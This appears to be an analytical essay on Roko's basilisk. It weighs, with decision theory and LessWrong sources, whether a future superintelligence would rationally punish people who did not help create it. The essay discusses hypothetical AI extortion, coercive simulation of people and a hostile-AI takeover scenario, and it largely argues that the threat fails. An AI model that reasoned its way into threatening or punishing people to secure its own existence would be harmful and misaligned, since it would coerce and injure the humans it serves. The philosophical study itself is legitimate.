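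A defender can reply that most of this detail is unnecessary, because the alien may simply think "I will punish this person if they refuse", which is easy enough to model. But this is the shared-reasoning reply again, and the thinker still doesn't know that this thought determines what the alien will do. The alien might relent, lose interest, or belong to a culture that forbids such punishment. It might also ask its superintelligence whether following through would be worth the trouble. If it took the advice, the thinker would have to predict the superintelligence after all.

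Simulating another mind takes both computing power and knowledge of what is in that mind, and the alien case shows that these two requirements are easy to confuse. A mind like yours takes less computing power to simulate, but you still need the knowledge. You can't say what a stranger in another city will have for dinner tonight, though the stranger is probably about as clever as you are. You at least know a good deal about human strangers, whereas nobody has any evidence about what particular aliens are like, or whether there are any.

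People are best at predicting those they know well. After years of acquaintance, the countess might have worked out without being told that the baron would expose her if she didn't pay him. Her prediction would have depended on what he was really like, so premise 2 could hold between them to some degree. But she would have learned this through ordinary contact with him, and the thinker has had no contact with an alien or with an AI that does not exist yet.

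## Why the AI could leave its threat unexecuted

The most common objection to the self-targeting argument is that punishing people cannot change what they have already done. This objection does not depend on how well a human can predict the AI. Yudkowsky called it the "most blatant obstacle" in a 2014 statement quoted in LessWrong's entry. It is decisive if the AI follows CDT, because such an AI would leave the thinker alone for the same reason that a Bob who follows CDT leaves Alice alone.

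A CDT agent can still have a causal reason to punish a past act. Courts fine speeding drivers partly so that other drivers will slow down, and an AI might punish one person to influence others who could see it. But this is ordinary deterrence, and the AI would have the same reason to punish the person whether or not they had ever thought about it. Roko's AI is also a singleton already in control of the future, so it would have little need to influence anyone.

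The objection is not conclusive for an AI with a logical decision theory. Suppose a borrower could leave town and never repay a loan. Once the borrower has the money, repaying gains them nothing, but if lenders can tell in advance who would repay, they will lend only to those people. Threats can work the same way. As the LessWrong entry points out, an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a costly threat.

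The borrower has a reason to be honest only because the lenders can tell whether he is. If they lent to anyone who looked honest, a borrower would do better to look honest and keep the money. Yudkowsky's main argument against the AI carrying out its threat is that it is like this second borrower, because the people it threatens can't tell whether it will.

### Yudkowsky's argument from bluffing

Step by step, the argument in his 2014 statement runs as follows:

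1. The AI gains if the thinker complies, and the thinker complies because they believe in the threat.
2. Carrying out the threat costs the AI something, so it does best if the thinker believes the threat and it never pays that cost.
3. The AI therefore has a reason to follow through only if the thinker would have seen through a bluff. Otherwise it could have had the same belief for nothing.
4. Seeing through a bluff takes very detailed knowledge of the AI.
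5. No human has that knowledge, or could get it by trying.
6. So the AI has no reason to follow through.

A bluffer normally has to do something, such as bet money in poker. The AI sends no message, so bluffing and making no threat are the same policy for it, which is to punish nobody. The belief in the threat comes from Roko's post and what others have written about it. Bob got nothing from Alice by never punishing, because she could read that policy in his code. People who can't read the AI's code may help it out of fear, even if it has the same policy.

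The possible outcomes are:

| | AI would really punish | AI is bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinker complies** | AI gets help and punishes nobody | AI gets help and punishes nobody |
| **Thinker refuses** | AI gets no help and pays to punish the thinker | AI gets no help and pays nothing |

If the thinker complies, the AI does equally well whether its threat was real or a bluff. If the thinker refuses, a bluffing AI avoids the effort of punishing them. A real threat is therefore better for the AI only if it would make a thinker comply who would otherwise refuse, so the compliance difference must be greater than zero.

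Yudkowsky compares the bluff to defection in the prisoner's dilemma. A player gets the best result in that game, $15 in the version given earlier, by convincing the other player that they will cooperate if and only if the other does, and then defecting. To be confident that this won't happen, the other player needs what Yudkowsky calls "some very strong knowledge about you". An AI that would really punish people corresponds to the player who cooperates, and a bluffing AI to the one who defects.

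The comparison is inexact because defecting against someone who cooperates gains a player $5, while an AI gains nothing extra by bluffing someone who complies. Bluffing saves it money only on people who refuse. A blackmailer certain that everyone would comply would therefore lose nothing by meaning its threat, like the baron whose threat was sure to succeed. Yudkowsky's argument requires some chance that people will refuse, which is a safe assumption.

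The thinker and the AI also lack the shared interest that players have in the prisoner's dilemma. There, both players do better if each can verify that the other will cooperate, because they then get $10 each instead of $1. Both therefore have a reason to study the other and to make their own intentions clear. Yudkowsky allowed that two AIs that knew each other well and strongly wished to cooperate might manage it. The thinker, however, does best by refusing an AI that is bluffing, and gains nothing by helping the AI prove its sincerity.

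A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that AIs probably can't extort humans in this way, but worries about what will happen once AI exists and the argument no longer applies. If the commenter means that AIs could threaten one another, the worry is reasonable, because they might be able to check each other's threats. But that is no reason to think that a human reasoning alone today can check an AI's threat.

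### What the AI would have to know

The argument looks stronger from the AI's side. Before spending resources on punishment, the AI would need to be confident that the thinker's choice had depended on whether it would punish. A thinker who only imagined the AI following through would have imagined the same thing if it were bluffing, and a superintelligence could work this out. The better it understands people, the more confident it can be that they couldn't check whether it was bluffing. So the AI's intelligence, which makes the threat seem frightening, is also a reason to expect it not to follow through.

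The time someone has spent thinking about the AI matters only if it has tied their choice to the AI's. To create that tie, they would have to do something more like mathematics, working out from a particular system's design what it would conclude about their ability to detect a bluff and what it would do as a result. Someone who has only worried about superintelligence in general, even for years, has not started on that calculation.

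If people learn that the AI does best by bluffing, they will stop complying, but the AI couldn't win them back by being sincere. They stopped believing in the threat because they read Yudkowsky's argument, which they would have read and found just as convincing if the AI were sincere.

By contrast, the compliant program described earlier gives in only if it can prove that the AI punishes refusers. If its axioms are sound, nobody can bluff it, because it can't prove that the AI punishes refusers unless the AI really does. An AI that wanted this program's help would therefore have to be willing to carry out its threat. The ability to detect a bluff is what would expose an agent to a real threat, and humans don't have that ability.

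### Punishing people who cannot check

Yudkowsky published his argument with some reluctance, because somebody might find a way around it. He said he knew of other obstacles but would not discuss them. Nobody can assess arguments he has not published, so the case has to rest on the one he gave.

Another commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asks why the AI couldn't reason that punishing people makes them slightly more likely to cooperate. If that made the AI more likely to exist, punishment might be worthwhile even if it used a lot of resources.

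This reply confuses the effect of believing in the threat with the effect of the AI's actual policy. Believing in the threat may well make people more likely to help, but the AI's policy makes a difference only by changing what they believe. Suppose 10,000 people understand the idea, and that those who believe in the threat have a 10% chance of complying, while those who don't have a 2% chance. Suppose also that people are very slightly able to detect a bluff, so that 51% believe in the threat if the AI would really punish and 50% believe in it if the AI is bluffing.

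If the AI is bluffing, 500 believers and 100 unbelievers comply, a total of 600. If it is sincere, 510 believers and 98 unbelievers comply, a total of 608. The AI gains eight helpers by being sincere, but has to punish the 9,392 people who refused. If nobody could detect a bluff, a sincere AI would punish 9,400 people and gain no helpers.

These figures are invented, but they show that the commenter is right that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't prove punishing people could never benefit the AI. If people's beliefs depend even slightly on what the AI would do, an AI that valued each helper enough might find punishment worthwhile. But its gain can come only from that slight dependence, however frightened people are. The gain also depends on compliance from people who judge the AI correctly, and they may be the least inclined to give in.

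*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a 2026 post by the LessWrong user Horosphere, instead proposes a way to make the threat less burdensome to carry out. Horosphere supposes that there are many universes and suggests that the AI could punish people in only a randomly chosen few. This would help a blackmailer whose targets could check its policy, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a severe punishment may still be worth avoiding. But people who can't check the policy can't tell one in a thousand from one in a million, or from zero. The AI could therefore keep cutting the fraction without losing any helpers, and it would do best by punishing nobody.

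Horosphere also considers the risk of retaliation. Other superintelligences might care about creatures like humans and attack an AI that mistreated them. If the AI expected to lose a millionth of its resources to such attacks, a policy of punishing people would be worthwhile only if it increased the share of possible worlds in which the AI existed by at least a millionth. Horosphere thinks it very plausible that the policy could do this, and that a millionth is probably far too high an estimate of the risk. Nobody has a good way to estimate either quantity. But if people can't detect a bluff, the AI gains nothing by actually punishing them, so any expected loss would make punishment a bad policy.

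### Whether a bluff is only the thinker's mistake

Horosphere also argues that if an AI with a logical decision theory can discard the reasoning, the thinker was mistaken to accept it, so such an AI can't bluff a thinker who reasons correctly. Defenders answer the detail objection in the same way. Horosphere grants that an AI following EDT could go through the argument and then ignore the conclusion, so this reply works only for an AI with a logical decision theory.

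Even for such an AI, anyone who gives this reply has to accept that being convinced of the threat doesn't make it real. A thinker who accepts an unsound argument can be as sure of it as someone who accepts a sound one, and may donate just as much. If so, the bluff succeeds, because the AI gets the donation without having to punish anyone, even though the thinker's belief is mistaken.

Whether the argument is sound also depends partly on the people who hear it. Punishing refusers is rational for the AI only if people's belief in the threat depends on whether the threat is real. If people would believe in it anyway, the AI gains nothing by punishing refusers, and an argument that doing so is rational must be unsound. So the more readily people accept the argument without being able to check it, the less reason the AI has to carry out the threat.

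Horosphere recognizes that the conclusion that the AI would punish people is self-supporting, and that the opposite conclusion may be too. To choose between them, Horosphere cites the many people who remain disturbed by the idea despite the arguments against it. But if counterarguments don't reduce these people's fear, the AI's real policy probably doesn't affect it either. The AI could then expect the same help from them whether or not it carried out the threat, so their fear is a better reason to expect a bluff than a real threat.

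### Threats aimed at the past

An AI that starts out with CDT might later abandon it for good causal reasons. Suppose it learns that the predictor in Newcomb's problem will examine it tomorrow and then fill the boxes. Turning itself today into an agent that takes only the opaque box will cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 there, so CDT recommends the change. If the predictor examined it yesterday, changing itself can't affect what is in the boxes, and CDT recommends taking both.

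Another LessWrong user, Tailcalled, applies this point to the AI in a comment that Horosphere quotes. Tailcalled accepts that becoming an agent that makes acausal deals may be useful for many goals, but only for deals "that start in the future relative to where you're deciding from". If the AI rewrote itself in 2090, it might gain from a policy of punishing people who refused to help it in 2091, since they could take the policy into account. It would gain nothing by also punishing people who had refused in 2030. The thinker reasons about the AI before it exists, so the AI's new commitments would not apply to them.

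Horosphere replies that Tailcalled is right only if we define usefulness in causal terms. Agents who take one box do better in Newcomb's problem although their choice doesn't cause the money to be there. In the same way, AIs that wanted to exist in as many universes as possible might do better as a group if they all adopted the policy of punishing people. A footnote to the post adds that CDT agents would not be the most effective in a universe with time loops, where "earlier" and "later" were not always well defined.

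Even if the AIs would do better as a group, a CDT agent deciding whether to rewrite itself considers only what the rewriting would cause. Horosphere's comparison with Newcomb's problem gives a reason for the policy to an agent that already considers logical connections between decisions, but it doesn't give a CDT agent a reason to become that kind of agent. The point about loops in time doesn't help either, because as far as anyone knows, the thinker's refusal comes before the AI.

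Tailcalled's argument does not apply to an AI that had a logical decision theory from the beginning. Nobody has shown how likely that is. An AI could understand these theories without adopting one, just as a philosopher can understand the case for taking one box and still take both. An AI that did start with such a theory could carry out threats aimed at the past, but it would still have no reason to do so against people who could not have detected a bluff.

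Designers could also build an AI that punishes people who refused to help, whatever its decision theory. It would carry out the threat even if it gained nothing. But its motive would come from its designers, and it would have that motive even if the thinker had never reasoned about the AI.

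## How accurate the predictions would have to be

Humans predict superintelligences badly, but that alone does not make the basilisk impossible. Acausal reasoning can work with a predictor only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, as Newcomb's problem shows.

### The threshold in Newcomb's problem

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *a*, whichever choice you make. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 × *a*, because the million is there whenever the predictor correctly foresaw that choice. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − *a*) + $1,000, because the million is then there only if the predictor was wrong. Taking one box is better when

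1,000,000*a* > 1,000,000(1 − *a*) + 1,000,

which simplifies to *a* > 0.5005. A predictor who is right 51 times in 100 is good enough. The threshold is this low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

The words "whichever choice you make" matter because overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose nine people in ten take both boxes, and a predictor always forecasts that people will take both. It is right 90% of the time, but it never puts the million in the box, so nobody gains by taking only one. For taking one box to be worthwhile, the probability that the million is there must be more than 0.001 (1,000/1,000,000) higher if you take one box than if you take both. With this predictor, the difference is zero. With a predictor that is right with probability *a* whichever choice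 you make, the difference is 2*a* − 1, which exceeds 0.001 when *a* exceeds 0.5005.

For an agent with a logical decision theory, the source of the accuracy also matters. A predictor could be right 51% of the time because it tests people for a gene that slightly inclines them to take one box. On the usual reading, an EDT agent who doesn't know whether it has the gene takes one box. An agent with a logical decision theory takes both, for the same reason that it smokes in the smoking example. The self-targeting argument needs an AI with a logical decision theory, so a weak correlation between the thinker and the AI helps the argument only if it comes from the thinker predicting how the AI decides.

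### Two predictions in opposite directions

In Newcomb's problem, one party predicts what the other will choose, but the basilisk involves two predictions. The AI has to predict how the thinker would respond to a threat, and a superintelligence might do this very well. The thinker has to predict whether the AI would punish a refusal, which is the less reliable of the two predictions.

The human has the role of Newcomb's predictor, as Alice did with Bob, even though the AI is far more intelligent. The predictor acts first, and here the human acts first, deciding whether to help based on a prediction of what the AI will do later. The AI then decides whether to punish people. To do so, it would have to give something up without changing what it has already received, much like a person who leaves the $1,000 behind. The AI's gain from punishing people therefore depends on how accurately humans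 predict what it will do.

The argument still requires the AI to predict the thinker, because the AI must have grounds for believing that its policy affects this person. If the thinker is only guessing about the AI, an AI that understands the thinker perfectly can tell that the guess would have been the same anyway, so it has nothing to gain from its policy. If the thinker understands the AI perfectly but the AI knows nothing about the thinker, the AI has no reason to expect this particular person to respond, and the thinker can foresee that.

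In the comments on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a LessWrong post, one commenter argues that if Newcomb's predictor tries to blackmail you, it must have calculated that you might accept. Another replies that "knowing that you might accept it is different than following through if you don't". An AI could be exactly right that someone has a 5% chance of giving in without knowing whether punishing people who refuse raised that chance.

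Studying decision theory does not close this gap, because understanding a decision theory, even very deeply, is different from implementing it, as a commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* points out.

### When punishing pays

None of the works discussed so far gives a formula for how well the thinker would have to predict the AI, so the condition below is an illustration, not a published result. Let *c*₁ be the chance that the thinker complies if the AI would punish refusal, and *c*₀ the chance that they comply if it would not. The compliance difference is *c*₁ − *c*₀. Let *G* be what the AI gains if the thinker complies, and *K* what it loses by punishing them, in the same units.

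With a policy of punishing refusal, the AI can expect *c*₁*G* − (1 − *c*₁)*K*. With a policy of never punishing, it can expect *c*₀*G*. Punishing therefore pays only if

(*c*₁ − *c*₀)*G* > (1 − *c*₁)*K*.

The left side is the extra help the AI gets from a real threat, and the right side is the expected loss from punishing a thinker who refuses anyway. If the thinker cannot tell a real threat from a bluff, *c*₁ equals *c*₀ and the left side is zero. The AI then never gains by punishing, however much it wants the help and however frightened the thinker is.

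The condition assumes an AI that compares whole policies, as a UDT agent does. It also assumes that the AI knows both probabilities, finds everyone who refuses, punishes nobody by mistake and suffers no retaliation. These additional assumptions make the threat look better than it would be in practice.

A thinker might instead detect bluffs as poorly as the 10,000 people in the earlier example, believing in the threat with probability 0.51 if it is real and 0.50 if it is not. If they believe in it, they comply one time in ten, as before; otherwise, they never do. Then *c*₁ is 0.051, *c*₀ is 0.050, and the compliance difference is 0.001. The chance of refusal under a real threat is 0.949, so punishing is worthwhile only if *K* is below (0.001/0.949)*G*, or about 0.00105*G*.

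If real threats and bluffs were equally common, this thinker would judge correctly 50.5% of the time. At the stakes in Newcomb's problem, where the large prize is a thousand times the small one, even that would just be enough. So a defender of the self-targeting argument is right that the thinker does not need to be a good predictor. The table shows how the limit on *K* changes with the thinker's accuracy and willingness to comply:

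| Chance of believing a real threat | Chance of believing a bluff | Complies if they believe | Compliance difference | Punishing pays if *K* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | Always | 1 | No limit |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | One time in ten | 0.08 | 0.088 of *G* |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | Always | 0.01 | 0.020 of *G* |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | One time in ten | 0.001 | 0.00105 of *G* |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Always | 0 | Never pays |

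The top row is Alice, whom Bob never has to punish. The bottom row is the frightened person described earlier, who has a 90% chance of donating regardless of what the AI would do.

Threatening something worse might make people who believe the threat more likely to comply. In the two middle rows with belief at 0.51 and 0.50, this raises the compliance difference from 0.001 to 0.01. But a worse threat only multiplies an existing difference in belief, so if the thinker believes a bluff as readily as a real threat, the compliance difference stays at zero. The difference could even be negative if the people best able to recognize a real threat were also the most stubborn, in which case a sincere AI would get less help than a bluffing one.

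When few people comply, punishment also takes more resources than reward as an incentive. A commenter on *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thinks that nobody changes how much they invest in AI because of Roko's argument, but reports having met two people who hoped that a future AI would reward them for helping to create it. An AI has to provide a reward only when someone complies, so a reward that uses resources worth *R* is worthwhile if (*c*₁ − *c*₀)*G* exceeds *c*₁*R*, where *c*₁ and *c*₀ are now the chances of compliance with and without a real reward. With the same figures as before, *R* could be as high as about 0.02 of *G*, nearly 19 times the limit for punishment. Fear may motivate people more than hope does, but if few people are going to comply either way, an AI choosing between the two would have a strong reason to reward those who help instead of punishing everyone who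 refuses.

### How much a very large gain could justify

The condition can also favor punishment. For someone unlikely to comply, punishing benefits the AI if the compliance difference is greater than roughly *K*/*G*. If the AI's gain from compliance is a million times its loss from punishing, a difference of one in a million is enough.

A defender can argue that the real ratio would be far larger than that. A superintelligence might come to control the resources of many galaxies, and punishing one person might use almost none of them. One person's help would raise the AI's chance of existing only slightly, but with so much to gain, even a slight increase could be worth a great deal. Suppose the help raises this chance by 1 in 10¹², and the punishment uses 1 part in 10³⁰ of the AI's resources. If the AI values all its resources equally, *G* is 10¹⁸ times *K*, and punishing is worthwhile if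 the compliance difference is above about 10⁻¹⁸. These figures are invented, and an AI whose goals were easier to satisfy would have less to gain. But they show that if the gain is large enough, the AI has reason to carry out the threat unless the difference is practically zero.

People disagree about whether it could be that close to zero. A LessWrong commenter recalls an earlier discussion in which someone objected that the AI might follow through even if there was only a small probability that punishing them was worthwhile, and asked whether the AI could really drive that probability below something like 1 in 10²⁴. By the commenter's account, Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, answered "Flatly: yes." The commenter explains that a superintelligence would know the person couldn't tell whether it was bluffing.

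This account is second-hand and gives no date or place for the discussion. Its paraphrase of the question is too loose to show which probability Soares had in mind. If he meant the compliance difference, a value below 10⁻²⁴ would be too small for the threat to work, even with the invented figures above.

Soares has used similarly small odds in a related dispute, where his reasoning is easier to follow. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposes that if humans build a benevolent superintelligence, they should use it to simulate worlds in which a hostile AI has just taken over. They would then give ten real planets to any simulated AI that spared the people in its world. A hostile AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare real people too, since it would have to give up only one planet to do so.

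Matolcsi quotes Soares's objection that surviving humans might be too rare to offer enough in a trade. Suppose that every quantum outcome occurs in some branch of the universe, and that survival depends on 75 lucky events, each with even odds. The chance of all 75 happening is about 1 in 4 × 10²². Soares calculates that the survivors could then hardly obtain one star for everyone else, even if they traded all their matter for it. Matolcsi does not believe the odds are so low. He adds that the survivors could include people in branches that split off from ours 200 years ago, when the outcome was less settled.

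Soares gets his tiny number by multiplying the chances of many independent events, and he only supposes that there are 75 of them. It would take about 80 such events to reach 1 in 10²⁴, the figure put to him. Nobody has listed 80 independent obstacles that would keep a thinker's choice from depending on the AI's, so the figure has no support as an estimate. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that people are very bad at reasoning about probabilities such as 1 in 10²¹, which is a thousand times larger than the figure put to Soares.

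A better argument for his answer needs no estimate. The compliance difference is distinct from the thinker's chance of being right. A thinker who tosses a coin to decide whether the AI would punish them has an even chance of being right, but the compliance difference is exactly zero because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the AI decided. An AI that knew everything about a thinker's reasoning could check whether any step would have come out differently if the AI had decided differently. It would probably find none, and in that case no gain could be large enough to make punishing worthwhile.

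The weak point in this argument is that the AI might not be sure the difference is zero, even if it is. With the invented figures, a chance of 1 in 10¹⁵ that the thinker had somehow reproduced the AI's decision and would comply because of it would be enough to make the threat worthwhile. Such a chance is hard to rule out, since careful reasoning about superintelligence might correlate very slightly with the AI's decision.

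But an AI that acted on odds this small would also have to consider equally remote ways for the policy to backfire. People who reason well enough to predict the AI might be slightly more likely to work against one that threatens them. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes the same point about people, who have to consider all kinds of extremely unlikely possibilities once they start reasoning about odds like these. A 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of gaining a helper gives the AI a motive only if these other possibilities don't outweigh it, and nobody knows whether they would.

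Soares's answer is therefore sound for an AI that can establish that nothing in the thinker's reasoning depended on the AI's decision. Nobody knows whether any AI could establish this with an error of less than 1 in 10²⁴. A defender of the basilisk argument is not in a much better position, because they have to rely on a correlation that nobody has detected and hope that the AI's gain is large enough to make up for how small the correlation is.

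### Finding people who lived long ago

The condition also assumes that the AI knows who the thinker was. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes three ways it might look for people to punish. It could examine the planet where it arose, perhaps searching the internet for people who had thought about it and refused. It could use data about such people to simulate roughly average human minds having the same thoughts. Or it could simulate classes of people, and even aliens, who might be in a similar position. Only the first method could lead it to a particular person.

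If someone left no record of having considered the threat and refused, the AI would have to infer this from other evidence, such as what they read, and even a very good method would pick out many people wrongly. Suppose that 1,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 thought about the AI in a way that a real threat could have influenced, and that the AI classifies 99% of people correctly, whether or not they belong to this group. It would pick out 990 people who belong to the group and 9,990 who don't, so only about 9% of the people it picks out would belong to the group.

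If nearly all of them refused to help and the AI punished them, most of the punishment would fall on people whom its policy could never have influenced. It would punish about 11 people for each one who belonged on the list. For the thinker in the worked example, the limit on *K* would fall from 0.00105 of *G* to about 0.0001. Overlooking people would use fewer of the AI's resources, but it would weaken the threat, because a thinker who expects the AI to miss them has less reason to comply.

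A superintelligence could probably learn far more from old records than any historian can, but it could not recover a difference that left no trace. Two people might read the same article about the basilisk one evening and never give any money. One lies awake working through the argument and decides to refuse, while the other forgets about it by bedtime. If neither mentions it to anyone, the surviving evidence about them could be identical.

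If the AI simulated typical people, it would not have to find anyone. It might learn how readers of Roko's argument respond on average, which could help it choose a policy. But punishing a simulated typical reader is not the same as targeting this thinker, whose own reasoning would have made no difference. If the thinker had never heard of the basilisk, the AI would have built much the same typical reader from data about everyone else and treated it the same way. The punishment also would not give the thinker a reason to comply, unless they cared about the simulated reader or thought they might be one.

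Some people would reply that a person is a pattern of thoughts, so a simulation with the same thoughts is the same person. That is reasonable for an exact copy, but a simulation of a typical reader shares only the thinker's thoughts about the AI, which many other people have also had, and not their memories or the rest of their life. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* considers a view, taken from a post by Stuart Armstrong, on which exactly one observer is "me, personally", the one whose experiences I identify with, even if the universe is full of simulated people asking themselves the same question. The paper does not decide whether this view is correct, but if it is, a simulated stranger with the same worry is not the thinker.

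To simulate this thinker rather than a typical one, the AI would need detailed information about them, so it would again have to rely on searching the records. If those records were good enough to reproduce the thinker's reasoning, the AI would also learn from them whether the thinker's belief in the threat had depended on the AI's policy at all.

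## Whether refusing, or not thinking about it, removes the threat

Whether the AI gains by threatening punishment depends on how likely the thinker is to give in, which people can partly control. The AI gains nothing by threatening someone who would refuse no matter what it did, or someone who stops thinking about it before its policy can influence what they do. An idealized agent could rely on either defence. Humans are worse at both, but they also need them less because they know so little about the AI.

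### Refusing with the letter in hand

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares test refusal on a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her target $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts her target perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. The program notifies the target by letter. Should someone who receives the letter pay?

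Agents who follow CDT or EDT pay, because the choice is now between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program. Both agents would have been better off if they were disposed to refuse, and both would have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refusing.

An FDT agent refuses to pay, even after receiving the letter. She treats her choice as determining what her decision procedure outputs when such a letter arrives, and the blackmailer's prediction depends on that output. If the output is to pay, the blackmailer runs the program and she loses $1,000; otherwise the program never runs and she loses nothing. A UDT agent also refuses, after comparing the policy of paying when a letter comes with the policy of refusing.

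A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends the letter to someone who would refuse to pay. But suppose the blackmailer wrongly predicts 0.09% of the time that a refuser will pay. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even when she holds the letter and knows that the blackmailer mispredicted her and that she will lose $1,000,000. It seems perverse for her to reason about never getting a letter while holding one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the conclusion is odd, but defend it on the grounds that agents with this policy lose less on average.

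Refusing and paying cost the same on average when the error rate is 0.1%. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so the FDT agent pays. (The paper prints this rate as 0.011%, but its arithmetic requires 0.11%.) Under FDT, then, an agent should refuse only when the blackmailer's decision depends closely enough on how the target would respond.

The same condition applies to Alice and Bob. Alice doesn't need an unusual decision theory to give in, because refusing would cause Bob to punish her later. If she takes his program as given, under CDT she should leave the money. To justify refusing, she has to regard his program as depending on her response, which is reasonable if Bob chose it by predicting her.

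Nobody has proved which decision theories resist blackmail in general. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they don't know whether FDT is the best decision theory, or even what "best" would mean formally. They also lack a general method for working out which facts depend on the output of a decision procedure. The mechanical blackmail problem avoids this difficulty by stipulating that the blackmailer's choice depends on whether the target would pay. If she ran her program regardless, refusing would not prevent the blackmail, and an FDT agent would pay.

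### Demands for too much

Refusing every demand is too blunt a rule when both parties could gain from a deal. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the split, both get nothing. A responder who accepts any offer invites the proposer to keep nearly everything. But LessWrong's *ultimatum game* points out that a responder who rejects every offer below $5 gets nothing if the proposer honestly believes $4.99 is fair and offers that.

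Yudkowsky suggested a rule between these extremes, which *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes. If a fair split is $5 each and the proposer demands $6, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer can then expect slightly less than $5 ($6 × 5/6), so demanding $6 earns no more than demanding a fair share. By the same reasoning, the responder should accept a demand for $8 with a probability slightly below 5/8.

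If the responder has an 83% chance of accepting the $6 demand, the proposer gets $4.98 on average and the responder gets $3.32, according to the Alignment Forum's *ultimatum game*. The responder loses money by following this rule, since always accepting would bring $4. But the rule gives proposers no reason to make unfair demands, and players who disagree slightly about fairness still usually reach a deal. The rule is an informal proposal because, according to LessWrong, nobody has derived a formal solution to the game from any plausible decision theory.

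Unlike someone making an unfair offer, a threatener brings nothing to share, so the counterpart of the fair $5 is what the AI would have received without threatening anyone. Yudkowsky's rule would therefore mean giving in to threats so rarely that making them gains the AI nothing. Let *G* again be the AI's gain if the thinker complies and *K* its loss from punishing them, and suppose the thinker would never help without a threat. The AI then gains nothing from a real threat if the thinker's chance of giving in is at most *K*/(*G* + *K*). This limit is 10% if *G* is nine times *K*, and about one in a million if *G* is a million times *K*.

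Nobody can be completely sure that they would refuse to give in. If the AI had a great deal to gain, it might have some motive to threaten even a very determined thinker, provided that the thinker could tell a real threat from a bluff. Humans can't tell the difference, and this protects them better than willpower does.

### Which demands are threats

An agent who refuses threats but accepts offers must be able to tell them apart. On the usual account, blackmail leaves you with only options that are worse than some default, while a trade leaves you with at least one that is better. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a LessWrong post, objects that nobody has explained what makes one outcome the default. A commenter imagines a stranger who will save a drowning child only for $1,000, which feels like blackmail even though the stranger is offering to do something good. The commenter also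 mentions firefighters' strikes, in which the union and the city each accuse the other of endangering people.

Another commenter suggests a test that doesn't directly mention a default, which is that you want a trader to choose you and a threatener to choose someone else. By this test, the AI's policy is a threat, since anyone it covers would rather it covered somebody else. A defender of Roko's AI could say that donors owe their help because people are dying, as the stranger owes help to the child. But even if they do, they can act on that duty to the people in danger while refusing to let a threat influence how much they give.

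### An AI that committed first

A blackmailer might ignore a policy of refusal. A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* points out that if blackmailers were known to disregard whether their targets would pay, refusing would no longer deter them. Targets would then face the threat whether or not they would refuse, and some might decide to pay.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes how this could lead to a race. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver now has to swerve, so each driver wants to commit first. If both throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash.

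Kokotajlo explains that an agent commits "first" if the other learns of its commitment before making one of their own, whichever comes earlier in time. An AI built long after the thinker's death could therefore still commit first. It would have to commit to punishing refusal without considering how the thinker would respond, and the thinker would have to predict this before deciding what to do. Refusing could then no longer keep the AI from adopting the policy.

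But throwing out the steering wheel helps a driver only if the other driver can see it. Likewise, the AI benefits from making a commitment only if the thinker learns of it, and someone who has read about Roko's argument has learned only that an AI might make that commitment. Kokotajlo's claim that bluffing is impossible in acausal bargaining doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's argument that the AI would bluff, because Kokotajlo is describing agents whose thoughts others can observe, and no human can observe the AI's.

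Ignoring the target's response is also risky for the AI, because the thinker may refuse anyway. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they use slightly different formulas for a fair bargain. Each therefore sees bullying in demands the other considers reasonable, and they go to war when they meet years later. An AI that could predict humans well would usually do better to find out whether threats worked on them before committing to one.

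None of this solves the problem for agents who can read each other's minds. Kokotajlo thought commitment races might be a serious problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent can easily resist acausal influence by not simulating the other party until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster.

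### When a human resolves to refuse

People usually decide to refuse a threat only after they have understood it. Someone might read Roko's argument, feel tempted to donate, and then resolve never to give in. If the AI bases its policy on what they would do, this late resolution can still protect them, because an accurate prediction would take it into account. The FDT agent likewise doesn't need to have planned her refusal before the letter came. But people break resolutions, and this one can protect them only if they would keep it.

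Some philosophers doubt that a rational person can form such a resolution. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if at midnight you intend to drink, the next afternoon, a toxin that will make you ill for a day. You get the money before you would have to drink, and you keep it even if you change your mind. Kavka argued that a rational person would know that, once they had the money, they would have no reason to drink the toxin, and so could not intend to drink it. David Gauthier replied that once you have formed the intention, the rational thing is to carry it out.

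Refusing the AI is easier than drinking the toxin because the AI sends no demand and sets no deadline. The thinker can refuse by carrying on as they would have anyway. Their resolution fails only if fear changes what they do, and even a donation made in panic gives the AI no motive to carry out the threat if a bluff would have caused the same panic.

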